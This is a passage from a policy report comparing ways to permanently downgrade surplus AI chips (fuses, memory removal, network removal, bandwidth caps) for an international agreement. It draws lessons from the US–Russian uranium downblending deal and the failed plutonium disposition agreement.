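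**Removed memory.** An AI chip's fast memory sits in stacks bonded beside the processor, so prying one off would probably ruin the chip. A manufacturer could instead disable some of the stacks. An H100 with two of its five stacks working could still do arithmetic at full speed, but it would generate text at 40% of its former speed. Training would also suffer because it needs several times as much memory per parameter as generating text does, though a violator could spread the model over more chips.

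Large AI data centres usually have one network that links racks for training and another that carries prompts, answers and files. Crews could remove the training network's switches and cables.

**Traffic caps.** A device on each rack's remaining connections could limit how much data goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch with a slow and a fast setting that inspectors could see on camera. They expect it to take less than two years to develop.

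The table ranks these changes from hardest to easiest to undo. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has tested all five against a determined state.

| Change | What it takes to undo | What inspectors can check | Cost to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses that circuits obey directly | Microscopic repair of every chip | Speed of a random sample; the chip's design | Depends on what the fuses disable |
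| Memory physically removed | New memory and new packaging, if the chip survives | Memory size and speed of a random sample | Severe |
| Training network removed | Weeks or months of refitting | Missing switches and cables | Small |
| Cap on each rack's traffic | Hours or days to bypass | The device and its setting; hidden links are harder | Small for text |
| Firmware limit | Minutes, for whoever can approve new firmware | Today's speed, but not tomorrow's | Depends on the limit |

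Removing the networking equipment is the easiest change to confirm, because an inspector can see that it is gone without learning anything about the owner's models. Fuses that slow a chip are harder to confirm. A speed test shows that the chip is slow but not why, and inspectors would need the manufacturer's design to be sure that the change was permanent.

Proposals for international agreements more often limit the links between chips than the chips' arithmetic speed or precision. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, five included limits on links and only two, both from MIRI, included limits on speed or precision.

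### How much slower links would slow training

Removing only the training network may slow a violator's training only slightly. Each of the 72 chips in a GB200 rack typically has a 400-gigabit-per-second link to that network, for a total of 3.6 terabytes per second. If each of the rack's 18 trays also has 400 gigabits per second of ordinary networking, the rack keeps 0.9 terabytes per second. Sending a one-terabyte update, the size for a one-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit form, would then take 1.1 seconds instead of 0.3. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the violator loses less than a tenth of its speed.

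A cap on the ordinary network would slow training far more. At 10 megabytes per second, sending the same update would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Training that exchanged updates after every 10-second step would run 10,000 times slower.

A violator would instead use methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. These methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange updates. Developers can also compress the updates. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained using both techniques, with its copies exchanging updates every 30 steps, compressed to about 1/146 of their 32-bit size. Scher and Thiergart think that exchanging updates every 100 steps, at a hundredth of their 16-bit size, is probably also possible.

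The table applies these settings to a trillion-parameter model with 10-second steps. It assumes that chips wait while updates travel.

| Training method | 10 MB/s per rack | 1 MB/s | 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 8-bit update every step | 10,000 times slower | 100,000 times | 800,000 times |
| Covenant-72B's settings | 10 times | 92 times | 730 times |
| Every 100 steps, compressed a hundredfold | 3 times | 21 times | 160 times |

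Scher and Thiergart suggest the lowest cap, although they would apply it to groups of 128 chips. In the earlier example of a 15-day run on a million chips, a cap of 10 megabytes per second would slow the run threefold, to about six weeks, while a cap of 125 kilobytes per second would slow it 160-fold, to more than six years.

Nobody knows whether these methods would work for a frontier model. In tests on a model with 150 million parameters, copies that trained for 500 steps between exchanges did about as well as ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. Covenant-72B used only about 20 copies, whereas a million chips would fill nearly 14,000 racks. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance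 State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay. This evidence favours caps for now, but a violator would have years to improve the methods, so inspectors might have to keep lowering the cap.

The memory wipes described earlier would make rare communication less useful. Inspectors also need only a limited slowdown. If 1.5% of chips are hidden, as the AI Futures Project expects, they could train about as fast as all the declared chips slowed 66-fold. Beyond a 66-fold slowdown, finding hidden chips would do more good than tightening the cap.

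### What a small test of the caps found

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the idea on two linked servers with two A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. Video needed less because each clip took so long to compute.

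They then tried to cheat with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm. Spreading the traffic out would not have helped much, because sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes 28 hours.

The test supports the basic idea, but it used only four chips, so it shows little about a data centre with 100,000. The monitor also ran as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its readings. A treaty would need separate equipment that the operator did not control.

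A strict bandwidth cap would also make loading a model very slow. At 125 kilobytes per second, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing model files through a server that inspectors trust, so that nobody could use the fast transfers to exchange training updates.

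Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. Capped racks could generate millions of attempts at training tasks and send them out as ordinary text, and a small hidden cluster could do the training. The cap would slow the return of updated parameters to the racks, since a full trillion-parameter set would take 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second. But LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters, which might be a thousandth of the size and arrive in under two minutes. Traffic caps would therefore have to be used alongside the list of approved models and could not replace it.

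### Chips built weaker for export

The best evidence on reduced designs comes from chips that Nvidia made for China. American rules issued in October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023 the United States dropped the link threshold and tightened the limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much slower arithmetic than the H100 but full-speed links and more memory.

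| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links within a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

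Serious training was still possible on the H800. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Its engineers adapted to the slower links, without having to undo the restriction, by designing the model so that each token's data went to at most four servers and by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

This is strong evidence against mild cuts but weak evidence against traffic caps. The H800's links were a bit less than half as fast as the H100's, and the cut affected only links between chips in the same server. A cap of 10 megabytes per second would slow a GB200 rack's connections to other racks by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Engineering that makes up for a twofold slowdown may not make up for one that large.

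The H20 shows how a chip can be weak at training and strong at inference. Its arithmetic is 6.7 times slower than the H100's. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) similarly describes it as about six times less powerful than the H200. But the H20 reads memory faster than the H100, so in the earlier example it could write up to 57 tokens a second for one customer, compared with the H100's 48. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 19 customers, compared with 150 for the H100, so an H100 can still serve more people in total. Long conversations narrow that gap, because the chip must also read each customer's stored conversation from memory.

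In April 2025, American officials began requiring export licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, though they let sales resume that summer. Each time the government had limited one property, Nvidia had designed a chip that was strong in the others. A treaty that set thresholds for new chips would face the same difficulty.

The H200 is a full design, and the US government now limits who may buy it and how many. According to Tang and Tran, the rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licences. China's total may not exceed half of comparable American shipments, sellers must identify the final users, and each chip must pass through an American testing laboratory, where the government collects a 25% tariff. Such testing could also help a treaty, because an independent laboratory can check new chips before anyone installs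 them.

Few H200s have reached China. In July an American official told Congress that the number was very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing also grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

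The rules changed again on 16 November, with new limits on selling AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, which include China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) indicates that the company chose to stop and that the government had not withdrawn its approval.

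### Altering chips that are already installed

The export chips were already weaker when they left the factory, but most surplus chips would already be in data centres, and there is little evidence on how well anyone could weaken those. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical proposal for chips that enforce rules on their own use, treats built-in hardware, retrofitted hardware, firmware and software as separate approaches. A factory can build a limit into the circuits and test it before sale, while someone altering an installed chip has to use the fuses and firmware controls its designers included.

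We lack published tests of permanently slowing data-centre chips that are already installed. Even if the chips have usable spare fuses, the manufacturer would have to reveal how the fuses work, and the other side would have to trust the explanation. Networking is easier to change because it lies outside the chip. Besides Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the network traffic of individual server trays.

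### When downgrading amounts to destruction

Permanently cutting chips' arithmetic speed comes closest to destroying them. If a state could permanently reduce a million H100s to the H20's arithmetic speed, the run that used to take 15 days would take 98. That is the same as destroying 850,000 of them, except that the state would keep all the memory bandwidth and much of the income from inference. As with destruction, the effect depends on how many new chips are made. If the state also added 100,000 new H100s a month, it could finish the run in about 1.9 months, compared with 3.1 months if it had destroyed every old chip.

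Removing the training network and capping the ordinary one is closer to storage. How long it would delay a violator depends mostly on where the removed equipment goes. If crews store the switches next door, the state could reinstall them in weeks. If they scrap the switches and the agreement limits production of new ones, the delay could be much longer. In either case, leaving the ordinary network uncapped would undo most of the benefit.

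A firmware limit offers less protection than storage. A chip in sealed storage must be powered up, tested and perhaps reinstalled before use, while a chip under a firmware limit is already running in a data centre and could return to full speed within minutes. Calling such a chip "downgraded" can therefore mislead, much as "diluted" can for plutonium that a state could purify again. An agreement should treat firmware-limited chips as chips in permitted use, subject to the same inspections.

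Permanently downgraded chips can still run inference, including for AI agents that do AI research. A state that considers those agents the main danger would gain little from turning its rival's H100s into something like H20s, and should prefer storage or destruction. Downgrading suits an agreement that mainly aims to stop large training runs. For installed chips, the most practical way to downgrade is to scrap the training network and cap each rack's remaining traffic. Crews could start doing this well before anyone learned to slow the chips permanently.

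## Turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel

Nobody has downgraded installed AI chips on a large scale, but Russia has done something similar with weapons uranium. Between 1995 and 2013 it diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold the product to the United States as fuel for nuclear power stations.

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the sale in October 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. According to *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* (Pavlov and Rybachenkov, 2013), many Western experts doubted that the Soviet arsenal was secure, and Moscow wanted hard currency for its nuclear industry. The two governments signed the agreement, which became known as "Megatons to Megawatts", in February 1993. USEC, an American state company until its privatisation in 1998, bought the uranium from Tenex, a Russian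 state company.

### How downblending works

Downblending lowers the share of uranium-235 by mixing in less enriched uranium, called blendstock. Russia started with uranium at about 90% and mixed it with blendstock at 1.5% to get fuel at about 4.4%. The amount of uranium-235 is the same before and after mixing, so for one tonne of weapons uranium and *B* tonnes of blendstock:

0.90 × 1 + 0.015 × *B* = 0.044 × (1 + *B*)

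*B* = (0.90 − 0.044) / (0.044 − 0.015) = 29.5

Each tonne of weapons uranium therefore became about 30.5 tonnes of fuel material. At that ratio, 500 tonnes would make about 15,260 tonnes. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* gives the actual total as 15,259 tonnes.

Russia diluted the weapons uranium with depleted uranium left over from Cold War enrichment, which it first enriched to 1.5%. Natural uranium, at 0.7%, would have been simpler to use, but the fuel would have failed international standards because the weapons uranium contained too much uranium-234 and uranium-236, which cause problems in fuel factories and reactors.

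Diluting weapons uranium was a wasteful way to make fuel. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, calculates that Russia used about 4 million separative work units to produce a year's blendstock, 885 tonnes for 30 tonnes of weapons uranium. That was nearly three-quarters of the 5.5 million it would have taken to make the same fuel from natural uranium. Timbie, a State Department adviser, concludes that the process made economic sense only as a way to get rid of weapons uranium.

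### What it would take to reverse

Engineers calculate separative work with a value function, *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), where *x* is the share of uranium-235. The work needed is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in. The function gives 1.758 at 90%, 4.059 at 1.5% and 2.808 at 4.4%. To separate 30.5 tonnes of fuel material back into one tonne of weapons uranium and 29.5 tonnes of blendstock takes:

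1 × 1.758 + 29.5 × 4.059 − 30.5 × 2.808 ≈ 35.9

Enriching the fuel material back into a tonne of weapons uranium would take about 36,000 separative work units. Making the same tonne from natural uranium would take about 190,000, so dilution undid less than a fifth of the original work. For a single bomb, a state would need about 760 kg of the fuel material and 900 separative work units, which the 5,060 centrifuges that Iran kept at Natanz could provide in about ten weeks.

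Russia could have turned a year's worth of diluted fuel back into weapons uranium in about three months with the enrichment capacity it used for blendstock, once engineers had rearranged the centrifuges. Dilution alone would therefore have been weak protection against a state with Russia's enrichment plants.

The protection came mainly from the steps after dilution. Russia shipped the fuel to the United States, where Russia could no longer re-enrich it, and American reactors then permanently destroyed most of the uranium-235 by splitting it. The spent fuel contains plutonium, which a state cannot make harmless by dilution in the same way, but the plutonium is inside highly radioactive rods on American soil.

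### What American inspectors saw

American inspectors monitored the work at four plants in closed Russian cities. Warhead parts arrived at two of the plants in sealed containers. Inspectors could not open the containers but could detect weapons-grade uranium from the gamma rays coming through the container walls. Workers then cut the parts into shavings, burned them to an oxide and turned the oxide into a gas for blending. Inspectors measured the shavings, watched the burning, and put their own seals on the oxide before it left for the blending plants, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013).

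At the blending point, one pipe carried weapons-grade gas, another carried blendstock, and they joined in a third. Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, describe the American instruments attached to the outside of the pipes:

- **Enrichment.** Detectors counted the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off and corrected for the density of the gas.
- **Flow.** A neutron source behind a shutter split a few uranium atoms, and detectors downstream timed how long the fragments took to arrive.
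- **Mixing.** The shutter on the weapons-grade pipe stayed closed for ten minutes in every twenty. If the same pattern appeared in the third pipe, the weapons-grade gas was really going into the fuel.

The instruments only had to measure the flow to within 20%, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, the American national laboratories that developed them, had to keep the designs simple because the instruments would run continuously in plants that Americans could rarely enter.

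Russia did not let Americans visit the sites where workers took warheads apart, and it classified the shapes of the parts. It also classified the exact isotopic composition of the weapons uranium, which is why it insisted on diluting the uranium in Russia. Inspectors could confirm that weapons-grade uranium was going into the blend, but the blending instruments could not show that it came from warheads. This limitation mattered for counting warheads but not much for removing bomb material, since any uranium enriched to 90% can be used in a bomb.

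The monitoring also started late. American inspectors made their first monitoring visit to a plant in February 1996. About a third of the fuel Russia delivered by the end of 1998 had shipped before monitoring began at the plants involved. The US government told GAO it had accepted this deliberately to get material out of Russia quickly. In late 1996 Russia agreed to stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. The continuous instruments reached the first plant in 1999 and the last in 2004, more than nine years after deliveries began.

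Russia had the right to check that the Americans were not enriching the fuel for weapons. Its inspectors could follow the uranium as far as the factories that made fuel rods, but not to the reactors.

### Disputes over price

The agreement nearly failed over money. Power companies normally pay one supplier for natural uranium and another for enriching it. USEC paid Russia promptly for the enrichment, which made up about two-thirds of the value of the enriched uranium. But American trade restrictions, which followed complaints that Soviet uranium was too cheap, largely kept Russia from selling the natural uranium that made up the other third. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) lists five delays in deliveries, three of them over this problem.

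| Deliveries halted or delayed | Cause | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Much of 1997, and late 1998 to early 1999 | Russia could not sell the natural uranium | Agreements in March 1999 between the governments and Western uranium companies |
| Late 1999 | Empty shipping cylinders were faulty | New cylinders |
| May to June 2000 | A Swiss company with a claim against Russia might have seized the payments | A presidential order protecting them |

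By the end of 1999, Russia had diluted 75 tonnes of weapons uranium instead of the planned 94. Under the March 1999 agreements, the US government paid $325 million for two years' worth of the unsold natural uranium and promised to keep it off the market for ten years. Three Western companies got options to buy most of the later supply, and Russia could take back whatever they did not buy.

Both sides also considered leaving the deal. USEC threatened to resign in 1999 unless the government paid it $200 million, because market prices had fallen below what it had expected. Officials interviewed possible replacements, and USEC stayed without the money. In Moscow the same year, a parliamentary committee debated withdrawing after critics argued that Russia was getting about a tenth of a fair price. The companies agreed in 2002 on a formula that tied the price to a three-year market average.

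Despite these disputes, both countries benefited greatly from the agreement. The uranium provided nearly half of America's reactor fuel and about 10% of its electricity from 2000 onwards. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's total revenue at up to $17 billion, compared with the $12 billion the governments had expected. In 1999 the sales brought in almost 3% of the Russian government's revenue. The agreement also helped disarm Ukraine. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, as compensation for 1,900 warheads that Ukraine gave up. Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium.

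### How much weapons uranium remained

Russia decided in 1992 that 500 tonnes of its highly enriched uranium was surplus to its military's needs, and it kept the rest. *Countries*, a set of profiles by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that Russia still had 680 tonnes at the start of 2024. The Swedish research institute SIPRI considers 672 tonnes of that available for weapons, give or take 120 tonnes. At 25 kg each, that would be enough for about 27,000 weapons, five times as many as Russia has.

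The United States has about 476 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for all uses, according to IPFM. It had eliminated about 141 tonnes by the end of 2012. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2013* notes, however, that most of this was not weapons-grade, and that the government had set aside 152 tonnes of surplus weapons uranium to fuel naval reactors.

Russia declined to extend the agreement beyond 2013, although a 2008 American law offered it commercial incentives to continue. Russian officials said their own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus. Worldwide, about 1,100 tonnes of uranium are still in weapons or available for them, and IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that the American and Russian effort to eliminate surplus material has stalled.

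The agreement therefore reduced the number of weapons Russia could build, but left Russia with enough uranium for several times its present arsenal. The main security benefit was that thieves and hostile states had 500 tonnes less uranium to steal or buy.

### Which of the conditions chips would meet

The deal worked because the diluted uranium had a buyer. Ordinary power stations cannot use uranium enriched to 90%, so diluting it made an unsaleable material valuable. But AI chips already have plenty of customers, and slowing them down reduces their value.

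Russia could also sell to its old rival, the United States, which already had hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium, so reactor fuel added nothing to its arsenal. But if China sold its surplus chips to the United States, or the reverse, the buyer could train models on them. A government could avoid this by buying chips only to scrap them, but it would get nothing useful for its money. At the replacement price used earlier, ten million surplus H100-equivalents would cost about $146 billion, more than eight times what Russia earned from the uranium.

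Verification would also be harder for chips than for uranium. A detector outside a pipe can tell weapons uranium from reactor fuel without revealing how to build a warhead, but no comparable external signal shows that a chip has permanently lost its ability to train AI models. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has been scrapped, but that leaves nothing to sell. They can also easily confirm that a data centre lacks the network needed for training, but the operator could install one later.

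The remaining condition was that nobody demanded the whole stock, and this is the one chips could most easily meet. Russia chose how much uranium to dilute, and the two governments never had to agree on how much it had. The same approach would suit Greenblatt's proposal to destroy only a fraction of each side's chips, since a dispute over hidden stocks need not delay the first shipment. But a partial reduction does much less to lengthen breakout time than to prevent theft. Russia had also stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons by the late 1980s, so it did not replace what it diluted, but chip factories at today's estimated output would replace ten million H100-equivalents in about three months.

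### Fuel is used up and chips are not

The most important difference is that a reactor destroys uranium-235 as it makes electricity, so every year of peaceful use leaves less that anyone could turn into a bomb. By contrast, a chip used for five years to answer customers' questions can still train a model. If chips failed at the rate the supercomputing centre NCSA replaced its H100s, about 96% would still be working after those five years.

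An hour that a chip spends on inference for customers can't be spent on training, but the chip could still be used for training in the next hour. Letting chips run only approved work is therefore like letting a state keep its centrifuges on condition that it uses them only to make reactor fuel.

Permanently slowing a chip, for example with fuses, would resemble diluting weapons uranium, because the chip would do less training per hour. Unlike fuel burned in a reactor, though, the chip would not lose any more of its capacity with use.

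A counter that permanently disabled a chip after a set number of hours would come closer, because approved work would then use up the chip. But a violator could seize the chips before their hours ran out. If a million H100-equivalents each had five years left, they could complete 125 training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To leave too little for even one such run, each chip would need to have under 15 days remaining. Inspectors would therefore have to add hours in small amounts, which would make the counter another kind of off switch.

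Manufacturers could also build chips with the parameters of one approved model fixed in their circuits. These chips could run that model but not train anything. Nobody can convert an H100 into one, so governments would have to scrap the old chips and give their owners fixed-model chips in exchange. This is probably the nearest equivalent to the uranium deal, because the dangerous stock would disappear, the owners would get something useful, and inspectors would only need to count scrap. But the new chips would lose their value as soon as customers wanted a better model, and the factories making them could probably make ordinary AI chips too.

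## The US–Russian plutonium agreement and its collapse

Russia found a buyer for its surplus weapons uranium, but surplus plutonium proved much harder to get rid of. The United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in August and September 2000, each promising to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016). Neither country appears to have disposed of any plutonium under the agreement, and Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

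### Why plutonium is harder to dispose of than uranium

Only an enrichment plant can turn diluted uranium back into bomb material. Dilution protects plutonium less effectively, because a chemical plant can separate it from other elements, and mixing it with other plutonium isotopes leaves a material that can still explode.

The agreement defines weapons-grade plutonium as having no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239. Plutonium that has spent years in a power reactor contains much more plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons and makes a bomb harder to design. But in *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?*, Podvig (2016) points out that this does not really make the plutonium unsuitable for weapons.

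American and Russian experts therefore judged disposal by different tests. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended the "spent fuel standard", under which surplus plutonium should become as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary spent reactor fuel. Russian specialists never believed in this standard, according to Podvig. They thought a reliable method had to change the plutonium's mix of isotopes, and they considered plutonium too valuable a fuel to throw away. The disagreement mattered little while both countries planned to burn their plutonium in reactors, which passes both tests.

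### What the two governments promised

In the original text, which IPFM's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* reproduces, Russia said it could not pay for its share of the work, and neither country had to build anything until donor governments had agreed on funding. The United States offered $200 million towards a programme expected to cost about $3.5 billion (Arbatov, 2016, *The Ominous End of the Russia-U.S. Plutonium Agreement*). The other large Western economies never raised the rest, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2025).

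After a decade with little progress, the governments rewrote the agreement in a 2010 protocol.

| | 2000 text | 2010 text |
|---|---|---|
| American method | 25.57 tonnes as reactor fuel, 8.43 tonnes immobilised with radioactive waste | All 34 tonnes as reactor fuel |
| Russian method | Reactor fuel, mostly for conventional reactors | Fuel for two fast reactors |
| Minimum pace | 2 tonnes a year | 1.3 tonnes a year |
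| Target for starting | End of 2007 | 2018 |
| American aid to Russia | $200 million | Up to $400 million |

At the new pace, each country would have needed about 26 years and finished around 2044. Russia would still have had about 94 of its 128 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, enough for more than 20,000 weapons.

Fast reactors can make more plutonium than they consume, especially if operators surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium. Under the State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010), Russia therefore had to remove the blanket around the sides of its older reactor, the BN-600, and run the newer BN-800 so that it made less plutonium than it burned.

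A tonne of plutonium would count as disposed of only after the other side had confirmed that the spent fuel met fixed criteria. Thirty years after leaving the reactor, each fuel assembly still had to give off at least one sievert an hour, measured from one metre away. A person standing there for about five hours would receive a dose that is often fatal.

Inspectors could start only when the plutonium reached the fuel factory, so they could not confirm that it had come from warheads. Either country could hide the exact composition of its weapons plutonium by mixing in up to 12% other plutonium, which did not count towards the 34 tonnes.

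### How each method could be reversed

A factory combines plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel. In the reactor, some of the plutonium splits, the rest comes to contain more plutonium-240, and the fuel becomes intensely radioactive. To recover the plutonium, a state must reprocess the fuel by chopping it up and dissolving it in acid behind thick shielding. North Korea reprocessed spent fuel in 2003. Fuel from fast reactors must also be reprocessed, but it contains more plutonium per kilogram, so the state has less of it to process.

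To immobilise plutonium, workers set it in glass or ceramic, seal it in cans, and place the cans in a larger canister, which they fill with highly radioactive waste. A state could still recover weapons-grade plutonium by cutting the canister open with remote-controlled tools and dissolving the contents.

To dilute plutonium, workers blend plutonium oxide with "stardust", an inert material whose composition is secret. They bury drums of the mixture in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository deep in a New Mexico salt bed. Dilution does not change the plutonium's isotopes, and the mixture has no strong radiation barrier. A state would have to dig up the drums, but could then separate the plutonium without heavy shielding.

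The table assumes 4 kg of plutonium per weapon, as in Reif's figure, and a plutonium content of 4% for spent fuel from conventional reactors and 20% for spent fuel from fast reactors. For diluted plutonium, it uses the 10% limit given in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disposing of Excess Weapon Plutonium*.

| Form | Strong radiation barrier | Recovered plutonium | Material to process for one weapon |
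|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel, conventional reactor | Yes | No longer weapons-grade | About 100 kg |
| Spent fuel, fast reactor | Yes | No longer weapons-grade | About 20 kg |
| Immobilised with waste | Yes | Weapons-grade | At least an eighth of a canister |
| Diluted | No | Weapons-grade | At least 40 kg |

No public estimates compare the cost of reversing each method, but a rough figure is possible for conventional reactor fuel. At 5% plutonium, the 34 tonnes would make 680 tonnes of fresh fuel. If reprocessing costs $1,500 per kilogram of fuel, a state with a working plant could recover the plutonium left in the spent fuel for about $1 billion. A state without a plant would first have to spend many billions of dollars and probably a decade building one.

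Diluting the plutonium would produce at least 340 tonnes of mixture. The US Department of Energy argued that retrieving it from the repository and purifying it would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. This argument is convincing about thieves, who would have to mine a guarded site unnoticed, but less so about the American government, which controls the site and employs people who know how to purify plutonium. The 1994 study had rejected dilution because the barriers did not seem strong enough to stop the country that owned the plutonium from recovering it.

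None of the methods was permanent. The agreement even allowed both countries to reprocess the spent fuel after they had disposed of all 34 tonnes, if they accepted monitoring and did not use the plutonium for weapons. Russia could therefore hope to use the plutonium as fuel a second time.

### The American fuel plant

The United States began building a MOX factory at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. By 2016 the expected cost of the American programme had passed $30 billion, or nearly $1 million per kilogram of plutonium. Russia's uranium had earned money, but turning this plutonium into fuel would cost far more than the fuel was worth.

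Russia had less trouble building its MOX plant, which was running in 2015, while the American plant never opened. The head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, said the company had built the plant in two and a half years for a little over $200 million, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. That cost is not directly comparable with the American figure, which covers the whole programme over several decades.

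The Obama administration looked for a cheaper method and chose dilution, which it expected to cost a third or a quarter as much. In early 2016 it asked Congress to end the MOX project. Members of Congress from South Carolina led a successful effort to keep funding the project, and supporters of the plant argued that Russia might never accept a change of method. The Department of Energy cancelled the plant in 2018. The government put the cost of finishing and operating it at $50 billion, on top of about $5 billion already spent, according to ExchangeMonitor.

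The United States started the unfinished building to dispose of old warhead cores, but the department now plans to turn it into the delayed factory for new cores described earlier.

Dilution created a legal problem because the agreement allowed methods other than reactor fuel only if both countries approved them in writing. The United States had given such approval in 2010, when Russia wanted to switch to fast reactors. In April 2016, a State Department spokesperson said that a new negotiation would not be necessary, but Podvig thought the United States would have to ask Moscow for approval. In the preface to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020), the chair judged dilution technically feasible but wrote that it did not meet the terms of the agreement.

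### Russia's suspension and its demands

In April 2016, President Putin publicly accused the United States of breaking its promises and of choosing a method that would let it recover the plutonium for weapons. On 3 October he suspended the agreement. In the decree, he cited America's inability to dispose of its plutonium as promised and "unfriendly actions" that threatened strategic stability (IPFM, *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation on the suspension*, 2016). The Kremlin also complained that Washington had not consulted Russia about the new method, according to Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US*.

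The Russian parliament then passed a law with conditions for resuming cooperation. The United States would have to:

- lift the sanctions it had imposed over Ukraine;
- compensate Russia for the damage from those sanctions, including damage from Russia's own counter-sanctions;
- repeal the Magnitsky Act, an American law that punishes Russians suspected of human rights abuses;
- cut its forces in countries that had joined NATO since 2000;
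- present a clear plan for disposing of its plutonium irreversibly.

Only the last condition, mentioned in Eurasia Review's *Putin Signs Decree Suspending Russia-US Deal On Plutonium Disposal*, concerned plutonium. The White House called the suspension disappointing and said the United States had kept its commitments. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency said the decision only strengthened its preference for dilution, so the suspension removed one of the few reasons Washington had for sticking with MOX.

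### Withdrawal and the return to reactor fuel

The agreement stayed suspended for nine years. On 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation. Vyacheslav Nikonov, a senior member of parliament, said Russia could reconsider if the Americans "behave well" (The Moscow Times, 2025). IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement had never legally entered into force, because Russia did not officially publish its 2011 ratification law. But the text required both countries to apply it provisionally from the day they signed.

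The 2016 decree also contained a pledge not to use the 34 tonnes for any military purpose, and the withdrawal law did not cancel that pledge. Podvig (on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2025) assumes the pledge still holds, but puts more trust in the fact that both countries already have more weapons-grade plutonium than they can use.

By then the United States had changed its method again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the surplus to companies as reactor fuel. The department is offering nearly 20 tonnes (Department of Energy, 2026). It chose five companies (Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear) and began negotiating with them on 27 May 2026. The companies would have to pay for building, running and dismantling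 any plant that processed the plutonium.

The department also decided in March to restart a plutonium processing line at Savannah River. In September three parties, two of them campaign groups, demanded an environmental review of the whole plan and hinted at a lawsuit, according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). Neither the department nor the companies seem to have announced a signed contract since then.

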